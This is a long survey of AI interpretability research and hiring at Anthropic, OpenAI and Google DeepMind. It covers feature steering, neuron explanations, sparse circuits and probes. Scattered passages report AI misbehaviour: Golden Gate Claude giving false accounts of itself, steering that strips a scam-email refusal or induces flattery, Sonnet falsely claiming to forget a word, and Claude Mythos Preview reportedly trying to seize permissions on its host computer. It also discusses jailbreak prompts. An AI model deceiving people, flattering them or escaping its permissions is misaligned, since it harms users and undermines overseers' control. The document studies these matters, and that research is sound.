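Templeton and colleagues clamped Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature (number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary) to ten times its highest observed value. Sonnet then claimed to be the bridge when asked about itself. Clamping a transport infrastructure feature to five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have.

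### A day with the bridge

Later that week Anthropic opened a steered version of Sonnet to the public. Visitors to the Claude website could ask it anything after clicking a bridge logo on the right of the page. Anthropic didn't give the strength of the clamp in the announcement. A notice under the replies said not to expect reasonable responses.

Anthropic gave examples of the model's behavior. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison, in *Golden Gate Claude*, called the demo "absurdly fun and weird". When he asked for names for a pet pelican, the model's first suggestion was Golden Gate. Its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels included instructions to wipe away any fog and leave the bridge open to pedestrians.

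In *golden gate claude, round 1*, the GitHub user riceissa (2024) tried to get Golden Gate Claude to stop mentioning the bridge. When the user asked why it kept doing so, the model replied that it hadn't, although it had begun by welcoming the user to the Golden Gate Bridge. The user then proposed a game in which the model mustn't mention the bridge or San Francisco for ten replies. It cheerfully agreed but repeatedly broke the rule. When the user asked where it was, it described cargo ships, salt mist and then the bridge, and it eventually wrote that it couldn't resist.

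These conversations suggest how steering differs from a prompt. If Anthropic had written an instruction telling Claude to talk about the bridge, the instruction would have been in the model's context, and Claude could have referred to it. With the feature clamped, nothing in the text explained Claude's behaviour, and the explanations it gave riceissa were false. Anthropic emphasised that it hadn't used a hidden instruction or retrained the model on texts about bridges, and called the clamp "a precise, surgical change" to the activations. That is a fair description of the intervention, but its effects on the conversation were imprecise.

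### Cause and effect, and safety

Golden Gate Claude is good evidence that the feature researchers labeled as the Golden Gate Bridge can cause Claude to talk about the bridge. They had chosen the label by reading text on which the feature was active. They then forced the feature on in conversations where it would have been off, and the replies turned to the bridge. Raising a feature that merely accompanied talk of the bridge shouldn't have had that effect. The public demo repeated the test on thousands of questions that no researcher had chosen, though without experimental controls.

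The demo is weaker evidence about what the feature does in everyday use. Ten times the highest observed strength is far outside Sonnet's normal range, and the feature might have effects there that it doesn't have at ordinary strengths. The Kobe Bryant experiment is a better guide to normal operation because the researchers removed features that were already active. The demo also doesn't show that Sonnet stores everything about the bridge in one place. On the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features included one for the word "bridge" in several languages and another for landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

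Anthropic told the public that it could change the strength of features for dangerous code, crime and deception in the same way, and that with further research the work might make AI safer. Templeton and colleagues had already done some of this. Sonnet normally refused to write an email asking someone to send the user money, but with a feature for scam emails set to ten times its maximum, it wrote one asking for a million dollars. When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", Sonnet praised them as an unmatched genius with a feature for flattery set to five times its maximum. The scam email shows that steering can remove a safeguard, so it could be used for misuse as well as for safety.

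The most encouraging case concerned honesty. The researchers asked Sonnet to forget a word, and it claimed it had, though its design doesn't allow this. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the reply. When the researchers set that feature to twice its maximum activation, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget things. Amplifying a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. This example used only one prompt, and the researchers already knew that the original answer was false.

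Templeton and colleagues wrote that they hadn't shown any feature to be useful for safety, only that many seemed plausibly useful. A model trained on millions of stories needs some way to represent lying, so a deception feature doesn't mean that the model deceives anyone. To use such a feature to detect lying, developers would have to know how often it stays inactive when a model lies. The team hadn't found a rigorous way to measure these misses even for simple concepts, and its dictionary lacked features for many concepts.

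The demo also left out the hardest part of the safety problem. Anyone could see that Golden Gate Claude kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, and Anthropic knew why because it had amplified the feature for the bridge. An interpretability team checking a new model for hidden goals would have to find the relevant feature without knowing what to look for, in a model that appeared to behave well.

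### Browsers, blog posts and vacancies

Anthropic published interactive feature browsers with both papers. The 2023 browser, from Bricken and colleagues, covered 90 dictionaries and let visitors search for a feature, see the text on which it was active and check which words it made more likely. The 2024 browser included maps that placed related features close together, with Alcatraz near the Golden Gate Bridge and Yosemite further away. The browsers continued the interactive style of Distill. They also had a scientific use, because sceptical readers could look up features that the researchers hadn't chosen to discuss and decide whether the labels fitted.

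Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explained the 2023 work in plain language for people who wouldn't read the papers. The post begins with the advantages of studying artificial networks, where researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the network on any input. It then shows why this access hadn't been enough, using the example of a neuron that responds to both Korean text and academic citations.

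The clearest attempt at recruitment came on 13 June 2024, three weeks after Golden Gate Claude. In a post on the engineering challenges of the work, Anthropic told engineers it was writing for them and urged those who found the problems inspiring to apply. The team of 18 wanted to hire at least five senior engineers and two managers, which would increase its size by more than a third.

One engineering problem described in the post was shuffling. An autoencoder has to see activations in random order, or it learns patterns that come only from the order. By the time of the 2023 paper, the team had 100 terabytes of activations, and each shuffling job had to read all of them, which took days. The engineers solved this by dividing the data into random piles and then shuffling each pile separately. They estimated that two rounds of this could shuffle 10 terabytes and three rounds a petabyte. Another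 problem was choosing examples for the feature browser. The team had to find the strongest activations of millions of features in a dataset of 100 million tokens, and then collect the text around each one.

Anthropic was therefore using its new prominence to fill jobs, and it told applicants frankly that much of the work would be unglamorous. It is unknown how many engineers applied because of the post, the paper or the demo.

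In an online discussion of the 2024 paper, one reader recalled that clicking on a feature in the browser soon after the release had brought up only a job advertisement. The reader wasn't sure, and was surprised when another commenter pointed out that anybody could view 1,000 random features from each dictionary, so asked whether the page had changed. Templeton and colleagues describe the links as leading to more examples of activating text and don't mention job advertisements. The reader may have seen an unfinished page or a notice that Anthropic later removed, but one uncertain memory isn't enough to show that the company put advertisements behind its features. The June post is much better evidence that Anthropic wanted readers to apply for jobs.

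### Reception in May 2024

Reactions to the paper were enthusiastic even before the demo appeared. In a post also titled *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Willison called the work a big advance and singled out the features for flattery and sarcastic praise as "delightful". He was interested in how language models work and what people might do with them, and in his posts on the paper and the demo he didn't present either as progress in alignment.

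Kevin Roose, co-host of the *Hard Fork* podcast, wrote about the paper in the *New York Times*. He presented it as good news that might help solve the black-box problem (AI companies' inability to explain their own models) and so make the models easier to control. At least one commentator thought the article was reasonably accurate but worried that it exaggerated the advance.

On AI forums, people discussed practical uses almost as much as safety. A developer might use a slider to adjust a model's humour or brevity, or to reduce its flattery, instead of writing ever longer instructions. Some users found it unsettling to watch Claude struggle with its own answers. Templeton and colleagues had described a similar discomfort when they raised a feature for hatred to 20 times its maximum and Claude alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it.

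Researchers disagreed more about how new the work was than about its results. Chris Olah thought it was important and had practical implications for safety. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind remarked that many people found the paper more surprising than they should have because they didn't know the earlier research, including the same team's own. Other groups had been steering models for some time without dictionary learning. The new part was steering a commercial model of that size with features that nobody had specified in advance.

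### Casper's objection

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, published ten predictions on 5 May about what the coming work would achieve. After the paper appeared, he argued on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research, that it fell short. He thought researchers should judge an interpretability method by whether it helps engineers, and that showing a feature has a sensible label and an amusing effect doesn't meet that standard. To meet it, he argued, Anthropic would have needed to use its features to do a practical task better than people could with existing methods.

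He also accused Anthropic of something close to "safety washing", meaning that it promoted its research as more important for safety than it was, and suggested that this might even be a main purpose of the work. As examples of the harm, he pointed to a viral 2023 thread whose writer treated an earlier Anthropic paper as if it had solved the central problem of AI safety, and to misleading evidence on AI that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave to the House of Lords.

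Anthropic's defenders had a reasonable answer to the scientific criticism. The team had asked whether a method that worked on a one-layer model would work on a large model at all. Nobody could test whether it beat the alternatives until that was settled, so it made sense to publish the result first. Some suspected that the team had shown only its best examples. One of the paper's authors denied this, and readers could check for themselves by looking at the 3,000 random features in the feature browser. But the paper does rely on selected examples in several places, as its authors acknowledge, and people who read only the news coverage were unlikely to examine random features.

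The charge about motives is the weakest part of Casper's case. Anthropic's researchers repeatedly warned against reading too much into their results, and others made the exaggerated claims he cited. It is fairer to say that the company published catchy statements alongside careful ones, and that the catchy ones spread more widely.

Casper was right, though, about what evidence of usefulness was missing. Templeton and colleagues compared their features with a simpler method, in which a researcher collects texts that contain a concept and texts that don't, then subtracts one group's average activations from the other's. They couldn't interpret the resulting directions, and steering with them mostly failed where steering with features had worked. But they gave the simpler method only the handful of examples they had used to find the feature, and it normally gets many more. They said that they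 hadn't rigorously compared the two methods and that the features' advantage might not matter in practice.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* did not compare feature steering with plain instructions. A user who wants Claude to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge can just ask. Anthropic correctly explained that its demo worked differently from a prompt, but steering would have to work better than a prompt in some way to justify training a dictionary with 34 million features.

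Later work mostly supported the doubters. The blog Astral Codex Ten wrote in 2026 that different teams mapping the same model got different features, and that features that had seemed crisp proved vague when researchers examined them more closely. Attempts to use the features for practical tasks, such as detecting lies, generally failed to beat simpler methods. Google DeepMind's team also moved away from sparse autoencoders. The blog's assessment doesn't settle how clamping compares with a well-written prompt, because it is a commentator's general judgment and lie detection involves reading a model rather than steering it.

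Anthropic continued to use the method for some purposes. In 2026, while testing Claude Mythos Preview, its researchers examined cases where the model had tried to break into the computer it was running on to gain more permissions. According to Astral Codex Ten, they found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active at those moments. When they suppressed these features, the model became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognise dangerous actions and hold back.

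## OpenAI's interpretability work before and after the Superalignment team

When Chris Olah left OpenAI at the end of 2020, some of his collaborators stayed, including Nick Cammarata, second author on *Zoom In*. Cammarata later had the idea of using one language model to explain the neurons of another, and OpenAI published the results in May 2023. Two months later it announced a new alignment team called Superalignment, which would last less than a year, and asked machine learning researchers to join.

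### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

When a model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, it takes far too long for people to read the text on which each one is active. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, read this text and explain the neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019.

The researchers repeated three steps for every neuron. GPT-4 first read passages marked with the neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the example "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". GPT-4 then received the explanation without the activations and simulated the neuron, predicting how active it would be on each token of a text. Finally, they scored the explanation by how closely the predictions matched the real activations; a perfect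 match scored 1.

Suppose a neuron's activations are 9 on "film", 0 on "Tuesday" and 8 on "actor". Given the explanation "cinema", GPT-4 would predict high, low and high activations, and the explanation would score well. If the neuron also reached 9 on "Ottawa", GPT-4 would fail to predict this and the score would fall, even though "cinema" correctly describes part of what the neuron does. Explanations of neurons that respond to several unrelated things therefore tend to score badly.

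Because the procedure needed no human reader, the team could apply it to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI said that the vast majority scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons weren't very interesting. People still wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation, and when a more capable model did the explaining. But they fell as the model being explained grew, which is discouraging because OpenAI eventually wanted to use the method on its largest models.

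A high score also doesn't show what a neuron does to the rest of the model, because the explanation describes only when the neuron is active. OpenAI's example was a neuron that activates on full stops, which might cause later layers to capitalize the next word or might count sentences. Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment and a co-author of the paper, said in episode 24 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023) that the team had found a neuron that was active on text about Canada. To confirm that label, he said, researchers would have to write new passages about Canada and about similar subjects, then check that the neuron responded only to the ones about Canada.

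*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reported a test of this sort on OpenAI's explanations. It checked whether each neuron was active on all the text that matched its explanation and on no other text, and whether changing the neuron changed the model's behaviour as the explanation implied. Even the explanations to which GPT-4 assigned the highest confidence did badly.

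The experiment was more useful as a demonstration of automation. OpenAI released the explanations, the code and a tool for browsing neurons, and invited other researchers to find better techniques. The paper's acknowledgements thank Olah, Neel Nanda and Anthropic's interpretability team for advice, so labs that would compete for the same recruits were also helping each other with research.

### A four-year offer

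On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they set a goal of solving within four years the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans). They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a very large scale. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike said this included chips the company had ordered but not yet received, and that the promise was the largest single investment in alignment to date.

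The team planned to train the automated researcher, check whether it was aligned, and test the checks by deliberately training misaligned models to see if they were caught. Interpretability's role was limited to the checking. Leike wanted some tests that developers never used in training, because a model trained to pass a test might learn to look safe without being safe. Looking inside the model for evidence that it was plotting against its developers would be one such test. The neuron experiment fitted the plan because it could use more computing power as more became available.

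Leike was less enthusiastic about interpretability than Anthropic was in its job advertisements. He told AXRP that it was "neither necessary, nor sufficient". He thought researchers might solve alignment by studying behaviour alone, and he had no good explanation of how fully understanding a model would align a superintelligence. He still thought it would be crazy not to try interpretability, given researchers' complete access to a network's internals. But he didn't think anyone had yet produced a "slam dunk" result on a language model. He would have been impressed if somebody had examined a reward model (the model that grades answers during training) and discovered something new about it.

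OpenAI invited successful machine learning researchers who hadn't worked on alignment to join the team, telling them "this is your time to make the switch!" Leike described the jobs in an interview with 80,000 Hours that summer. The host, Rob Wiblin, said he hoped the interview would lead to lots of great applications. The team wanted research engineers, research scientists and research managers, all of whom would write code and run experiments. Leike expected to hire at least ten people by the end of the year. Applicants didn't need a PhD, even for the scientist roles, and most of the people he hoped to hire had no alignment experience because so few people had any. He thought this might help, because they would see the problems afresh.

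This was less restrictive than Anthropic's requirement that its interpretability scientists already have worked on interpretability. Leike suggested that somebody from another science could spend six months reimplementing published machine learning papers and then apply. He advised people against starting a PhD, because they might not have time to finish it before the work mattered. The standard was still high. After a technical screening and an introductory chat, candidates usually had two to four interviews on coding or machine learning and another on culture fit.

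Wiblin also asked about people who feared that working at OpenAI would speed up the development of dangerous AI. Leike replied that they shouldn't apply to the team that made models more capable, though he wouldn't promise that alignment research didn't also speed up that development. He thought they underestimated the career capital they would gain, the skills and experience they could take to another job. That argument applies to almost any job at a leading lab, regardless of what it contributes to safety.

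When Wiblin mentioned critics who considered alignment unsolvable, Leike said they were "indirectly doing recruiting for us" by drawing attention to the problem. He also believed that ChatGPT's success had increased machine learning researchers' interest in alignment over the previous six months. If he was right, a rise in applications after July 2023 would have had at least two causes besides the announcement. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the number of applicants.

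In December OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, launched *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme for outside research. Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. The listed subjects included interpretability, with an AI lie detector as a possible goal, and OpenAI again said that applicants needed no experience of alignment. Students who entered the field through the fellowship and its publicity would not appear in OpenAI's hiring figures.

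### A small group and a broken promise

In July 2023, Leike estimated that the Superalignment team had about 20 people and thought it might reach 30 by the end of the year. He estimated that more than a hundred people elsewhere in OpenAI were working on aligning its current products.

The interpretability groups within the Superalignment team were small. William Saunders, who devised the simulation and scoring method for the neuron paper, was promoted to manage a group of four. They studied how a model's features work in context, and their research led to Transformer Debugger, a tool that OpenAI released publicly. Other members of the alignment team worked on sparse autoencoders, so OpenAI had more than four people working on interpretability, but Anthropic's interpretability team had 17 members by April 2024. Saunders resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, after three years there.

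Leike resigned in mid-May 2024, the same week Sutskever left, and OpenAI then disbanded the team (Popular Science, *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*). Leike wrote publicly that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for this research, but that he had long disagreed with its leaders about priorities. He also said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

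Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to the 20 per cent of computing power it had been promised. It had to rely on a far smaller share of the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. One of these people said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It might have meant 20 per cent every year for four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the last year.

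Fortune's sources were anonymous, but Leike also complained publicly that the team had been short of resources. The shortage mattered to recruits because access to computing power was the clearest advantage OpenAI had over a university, and Leike had described the strategy as turning that power into alignment. Anyone who joined mainly for the 20 per cent relied on a promise that the company didn't keep.

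### Sixteen million features in GPT-4

On 6 June 2024, about three weeks after Leike resigned, OpenAI published *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4*. Jeffrey Wu, Leo Gao and two colleagues had trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. Anthropic had published its features from Claude 3 Sonnet 16 days earlier.

The OpenAI researchers changed the autoencoder to keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token and set the others to zero, instead of penalising active features as Anthropic's version does. If the strengths were 3, 1 and 0.2 and the autoencoder could keep two, it would keep the 3 and the 1. Keeping a fixed number avoids the shrinkage that the penalty causes. The researchers still have to choose that number, and a text with more concepts than that will lose some of them.

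The team reported that results improved smoothly and predictably as the autoencoders got larger. One feature was active on statements that things, especially people, are flawed, such as remarks about a toddler's bad days and software with "warts". But many features had no clear pattern or were sometimes active on text unrelated to their apparent meaning. The team also had no good way to check its interpretations.

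OpenAI also measured how much the autoencoder left out. When GPT-4's real activations were replaced with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model performed only as well as one trained with about a tenth of the computing power. This measure is more informative than the share of variation that an autoencoder explains, because a small error in the activations might greatly affect the model's answers. OpenAI thought a complete map of a leading model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features. Even a complete list of features wouldn't explain how the model computes them or how it uses them.

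The company hoped to use the features to monitor and steer its models. It published the code, a feature browser and a set of autoencoders for the small version of GPT-2, but nothing like Golden Gate Claude that the public could talk to. The work still drew press coverage. Tom's Guide's *Nobody knows how ChatGPT thinks* reported in its headline that OpenAI said it was getting closer to "cracking the mystery", and later repeated the warning that finding features is only one step.

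### Publishing while people leave

A result like this can improve an employer's reputation even with readers who doubt the method. After OpenAI published the neuron explanations in 2023, one reader commented in a discussion titled *New OpenAI Paper* on the forum LessWrong. The reader expected little from the approach but found it "extremely reassuring" that the company had made the effort, and took the paper as a sign of OpenAI's priorities. This is only one comment, from before the resignations, but it suggests how a prospective applicant might have read the GPT-4 paper a year later.

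Training autoencoders on GPT-4 takes months of preparation, so the researchers probably did most of the work for the paper while the Superalignment team still existed. The acknowledgements thank both Leike and Sutskever. The paper was good evidence that OpenAI had employed capable interpretability researchers and let them study its best model, but applicants couldn't infer from it whether the next project would get the same support.

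The resignations were better evidence about OpenAI's commitment to safety work. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the departures were themselves cause for alarm. On this view, people who believe that AI could be catastrophic were giving up perhaps their best opportunity to prevent it, and would do so only if OpenAI had abandoned its commitment. The argument has force because these employees gave up well-paid jobs, while a company can publish a finished paper with little effort. But it goes too far because it depends on the assumption that leaving OpenAI meant giving up the work. Leike joined Anthropic the same month and continued alignment research there.

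More people left over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) in August that only about 16 remained of the roughly 30 staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things a person can). He described people "individually giving up" rather than leaving in a coordinated walkout. Kokotajlo is a critic of the company, and his figures are estimates that cover much more than interpretability.

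A paper can attract people to interpretability while a resignation discourages them from joining the lab that published it. A student might read about the GPT-4 features, decide to work on interpretability, notice who was leaving OpenAI, and apply to Anthropic instead. OpenAI's publicity would then have drawn someone into the field without adding to its own applications.

The team's research outlasted its reputation as an employer. In December 2024, *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht), a set of notes for a university class, assigned the neuron paper to students and called its creators the "departed but not forgotten" OpenAI interpretability team. This was partly wrong, because Leo Gao and Dan Mossing, who both co-wrote the neuron paper, were still publishing interpretability research at OpenAI almost a year later.

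### Networks with most of the connections removed

For their next major result, OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Mossing and four colleagues trained models that were less tangled to begin with, whereas neuron explanations and sparse autoencoders try to untangle an ordinary model after training. The researchers used much the same design as GPT-2 but forced the great majority of the weights to be zero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so each neuron had only a few dozen connections instead of thousands.

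The researchers then gave the models simple tasks and removed as much of each model as they could without spoiling its performance. The part that remained was the circuit for the task. The accompanying paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), reports that the circuits in sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well.

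One task was to close a quotation in Python code, where text that opens with a single quotation mark has to end with one, and likewise for double marks. The circuit works in stages:

1. The model records single and double marks in separate channels, which are individual numbers in the list it keeps for each token.
2. Two neurons in the first layer combine these channels. One signals that a quotation mark of either type is present, and the other signals which type it is.
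3. At the end of the text, an attention step in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark. It skips the words in between and copies the second signal forward.
4. The model predicts a closing mark of the same type.

A programmer might have written much the same procedure. The researchers also checked that the circuit caused the behaviour. It could do the task with the rest of the model removed, and the model failed when they deleted only the circuit. The 2023 neuron explanations lacked this kind of evidence because they only predicted when a neuron would be active.

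The results were less complete for harder tasks. For example, to work out what type of data a variable holds, the model copies the variable's name to where the code defines it, and later copies the type from there to where the code uses it. The researchers could explain only part of this circuit, but that was enough to predict some of the model's behaviour.

Sparse models also need more computing power to train and run than ordinary models of the same ability. At a fixed size, more zero weights made a model easier to understand but worse at predicting text, while a larger model could be better in both respects. The sparse models were still far smaller than commercial ones, and much of what they computed remained unexplained. One possible way to avoid the extra computation is to train a sparse model together with "bridges", which convert its activations into those of an existing ordinary model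 and back. Layers from the two models can then be combined and still predict text, so researchers might use the sparse model to study the ordinary one.

OpenAI called the project "a very ambitious bet". It contrasted this research with reading the reasoning that some models write out before answering, which it considered immediately useful but likely to become less reliable. Other researchers have since built on the sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

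### The current team

Mossing, who was a neuroscientist before he moved into AI, now leads OpenAI's interpretability team. In his MATS mentor profile, *Dan Mossing*, he says he is most interested in simple, practical methods for making models safer. That sounds more modest than the sparse-circuits project, so a newcomer who knew only the team's best-known recent paper might misjudge what he wants to work on.

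OpenAI has advertised for a *Researcher, Interpretability* at $295,000–445,000 a year plus equity. The post is in San Francisco, within Safety Systems, the part of OpenAI responsible for the safety of its models. A copy of the advertisement on the job site ResumeGeni is dated 7 March 2026. The top of Anthropic's range for interpretability scientists was nearly twice as high that month.

In its advertisement for scientists, OpenAI asks for more commitment to safety than Anthropic does. It wants people enthusiastic about long-term AI safety who have "thought deeply about technical paths to safe AGI". It also looks for a PhD or research experience, at least two years of research engineering, and a background in AI safety, mechanistic interpretability or "spiritually related disciplines". In 2023, Leike was happy to hire good machine learning researchers and let them learn about alignment on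 the job. The later advertisement suits people already in or close to the field, so it is less likely to bring in complete newcomers.

OpenAI's advertisement doesn't give the team's size, and there seems to be no public figure for 2026. An applicant also has reason to ask how long the team is likely to last. In February 2026 Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had closed another group, set up in 2024 to promote its stated mission, and moved its seven employees elsewhere. The group was the second team with "alignment" in its name that OpenAI had publicly announced and then dissolved within two years, though it didn't do interpretability research.

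## Google DeepMind's interpretability team and its trainees

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, has spent years teaching the subject to people outside his team. He posts videos and advice online, and through MATS he takes on a new group of trainees about every six months. His influence is harder to measure than that of Golden Gate Claude. That demonstration was online for a day, so researchers could look for a jump in applications afterwards, but someone who came to the field through Nanda might have followed his work for a year before applying for anything.

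### Videos, blog posts and free autoencoders

Nanda joined Google DeepMind expecting to do research, but he took over the interpretability team when its previous lead stepped down, although he had no management experience. He was 26 and had no PhD when Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in July 2025.

He once wrote a blog post every day for a month to get over his perfectionism, and Wiblin credits those posts with helping to seed the field. He has also posted unedited three-hour YouTube videos of himself reading and commenting on well-known papers. One has 30,000 views, a small audience compared with a *New York Times* article's, but people who sit through three hours on a technical paper are probably much closer to doing research than people who read the news.

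His team also gave away Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders that it trained on the activations of Gemma 2, a family of language models anyone can download. The collection includes autoencoders for the versions that Google tuned for conversation. As Nanda pointed out to Wiblin, training an autoencoder takes a lot of computing power but using one takes little, so a student with few computing resources could skip the training. Users of Gemma Scope could choose a feature and run the experiment themselves, whereas visitors to Golden Gate Claude talked to a model in which Anthropic had already chosen and clamped one.

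Nanda thinks interpretability has attracted too large a share of the people going into alignment. He told Wiblin that it tends to be oversubscribed because its puzzles appeal so strongly to a certain kind of person, and because it has better learning materials than newer areas such as AI control, which looks for safeguards that work even if a model is misaligned. He wants more people in every area, but he advised anyone without a strong preference to pick a more neglected one. His explanation is an impression, though one informed by seeing many applicants. He did not mention the fame of the labs as a reason.

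Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have published the size of his team. *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, its list of the team's informal reports, lists seven authors for the first one, in April 2024. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists eight for a post the team published in December 2025, and five people appear in both. Author lists are an unreliable guide to team size, as Anthropic's papers showed, but these suggest a smaller team than Anthropic's 17.

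### Twelve hours of research to apply

Nanda chooses his trainees by having applicants do research. In his 2025 call for applicants, *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*, he asked each of them to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and to write up what they had learned. He said he wanted the most promising people, whatever their credentials, and that his ideal application would teach him something new. He also encouraged applicants to use language models for coding and writing.

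About 32 people would go on to a five-week online phase, with three weeks of part-time learning followed by two weeks of full-time work on a project in pairs. Nanda would then pick about eight, based largely on those projects, for 12 weeks in Berkeley, where each pair would write a paper and meet him for an hour and a half a week. Trainees received a stipend throughout. Nanda had used a similar method since at least the winter of 2023–24. According to MATS, his trainees that winter took a month-long remote course that ended in a research sprint and helped determine who continued.

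He also warned applicants that some people had found the competition for the eight places very stressful, and that the online phase had little structure because he was supervising more than 30 people alone.

Nanda doesn't appear to have published how many people apply. *MATS fellow selection*, an unsigned statistical analysis of applications to the programme, leaves him out of its comparisons between mentors because he runs his own selection process alongside the main one. Outsiders can work out the odds only for people who reach the online phase, about one in four of whom get to Berkeley. His stream has regular deadlines and a single subject, so a count of its applicants before and after May 2024 would be some of the best evidence on whether Golden Gate Claude drew people in.

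A 12-hour application task probably discourages people who are only mildly interested, but it may also draw some people into research, including applicants who are rejected. Nanda wrote that unsuccessful applicants had sometimes told him they enjoyed the task so much that it convinced them to pursue a research career. These applicants were already interested enough to give up a weekend for it, and Nanda's account reflects well on his own programme.

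The stream also supplies people to other parts of the field. In the eighth round of MATS, five people who didn't get past Nanda's online phase to a place in Berkeley found other mentors in the programme as a result of taking part. He helped another eight to ten people without Berkeley places turn their projects into papers.

Nanda's advertising reached beyond the AI safety community. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) announced the next round, again with about 32 online places, on DMANET, a mailing list for discrete mathematics and algorithms. Many of the list's subscribers had presumably never considered working on alignment.

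### Seven of fifty

By August 2025 Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 papers through MATS. Seven of the 50 were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two more were leading research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In May 2026 his MATS mentor page, *Neel Nanda*, gave the number of trainees he had worked with as about 60, but the biography further down gave about 50 alumni. The difference may be people who hadn't finished yet, or one of the figures may be out of date.

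Seven out of 50 is 14 per cent, which gives applicants a rough idea of how often the programme has led to a job of this kind. It doesn't show what attracted those seven to the programme. They might have come for Nanda's teaching, Google DeepMind's name or the chance of a job, or because they already worked on interpretability and wanted a better supervisor.

It doesn't show that the training got them their jobs, either. Arthur Conmy, one of the seven, and Josh Engels, another former trainee, had each written several good interpretability papers before Nanda supervised them. Both now work for Nanda, who persuaded Engels to leave his PhD a few years early. They might well have reached a leading lab anyway. There is better evidence that the programme trains newcomers. Five of the eight people in one Berkeley group had minimal experience of interpretability when they started, and Nanda says all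 his recent trainees had published at a top machine learning conference.

### A test that sparse autoencoders lost

In April 2024, Google DeepMind said the team's two main goals were to study the basic science of sparse autoencoders and to scale them to larger models. Anthropic and OpenAI published their own large autoencoders within the next two months, so all three labs were working on the same method.

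For the first half of that year, Nanda's team tried to make autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately from the same number of features. The scores improved, but it was unclear how much the improvement mattered. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) admitted that he hadn't learned much in those six months. He learned more once the team began asking what it could do with the technique.

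*Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, reports one of these tests. The researchers wanted to tell from a model's activations whether the user was asking for help with something harmful. They compared autoencoders with a linear probe, which gives the activations $x$ a score of

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

and learns the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ from labelled examples. A high score means a harmful request. The autoencoder version replaced the activations with the strengths of a small set $S$ of features:

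$$s(x) = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i f_i(x)$$

Smith and colleagues expected the linear probe to do at least as well on prompts like those in its training data. But because it can use every activation, it might also learn accidental patterns in that data. They thought a probe with only a few meaningful features would be less likely to do this, and so would work better on unfamiliar prompts.

They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts given to a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Some were harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as questions asking how many words a dangerous request contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with two jailbreaks and two types of harmless prompt that the probes hadn't seen.

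The linear probe almost always ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, with a rate of 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe with a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

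A second comparison showed that this was partly because the autoencoder had lost some of the information the probe needed. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the probe's score fell by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

The autoencoders were useful for checking the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, which also helped the linear probe. But this advantage may be small. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper that Nanda co-wrote, reports that simpler methods detected such flaws about as well.

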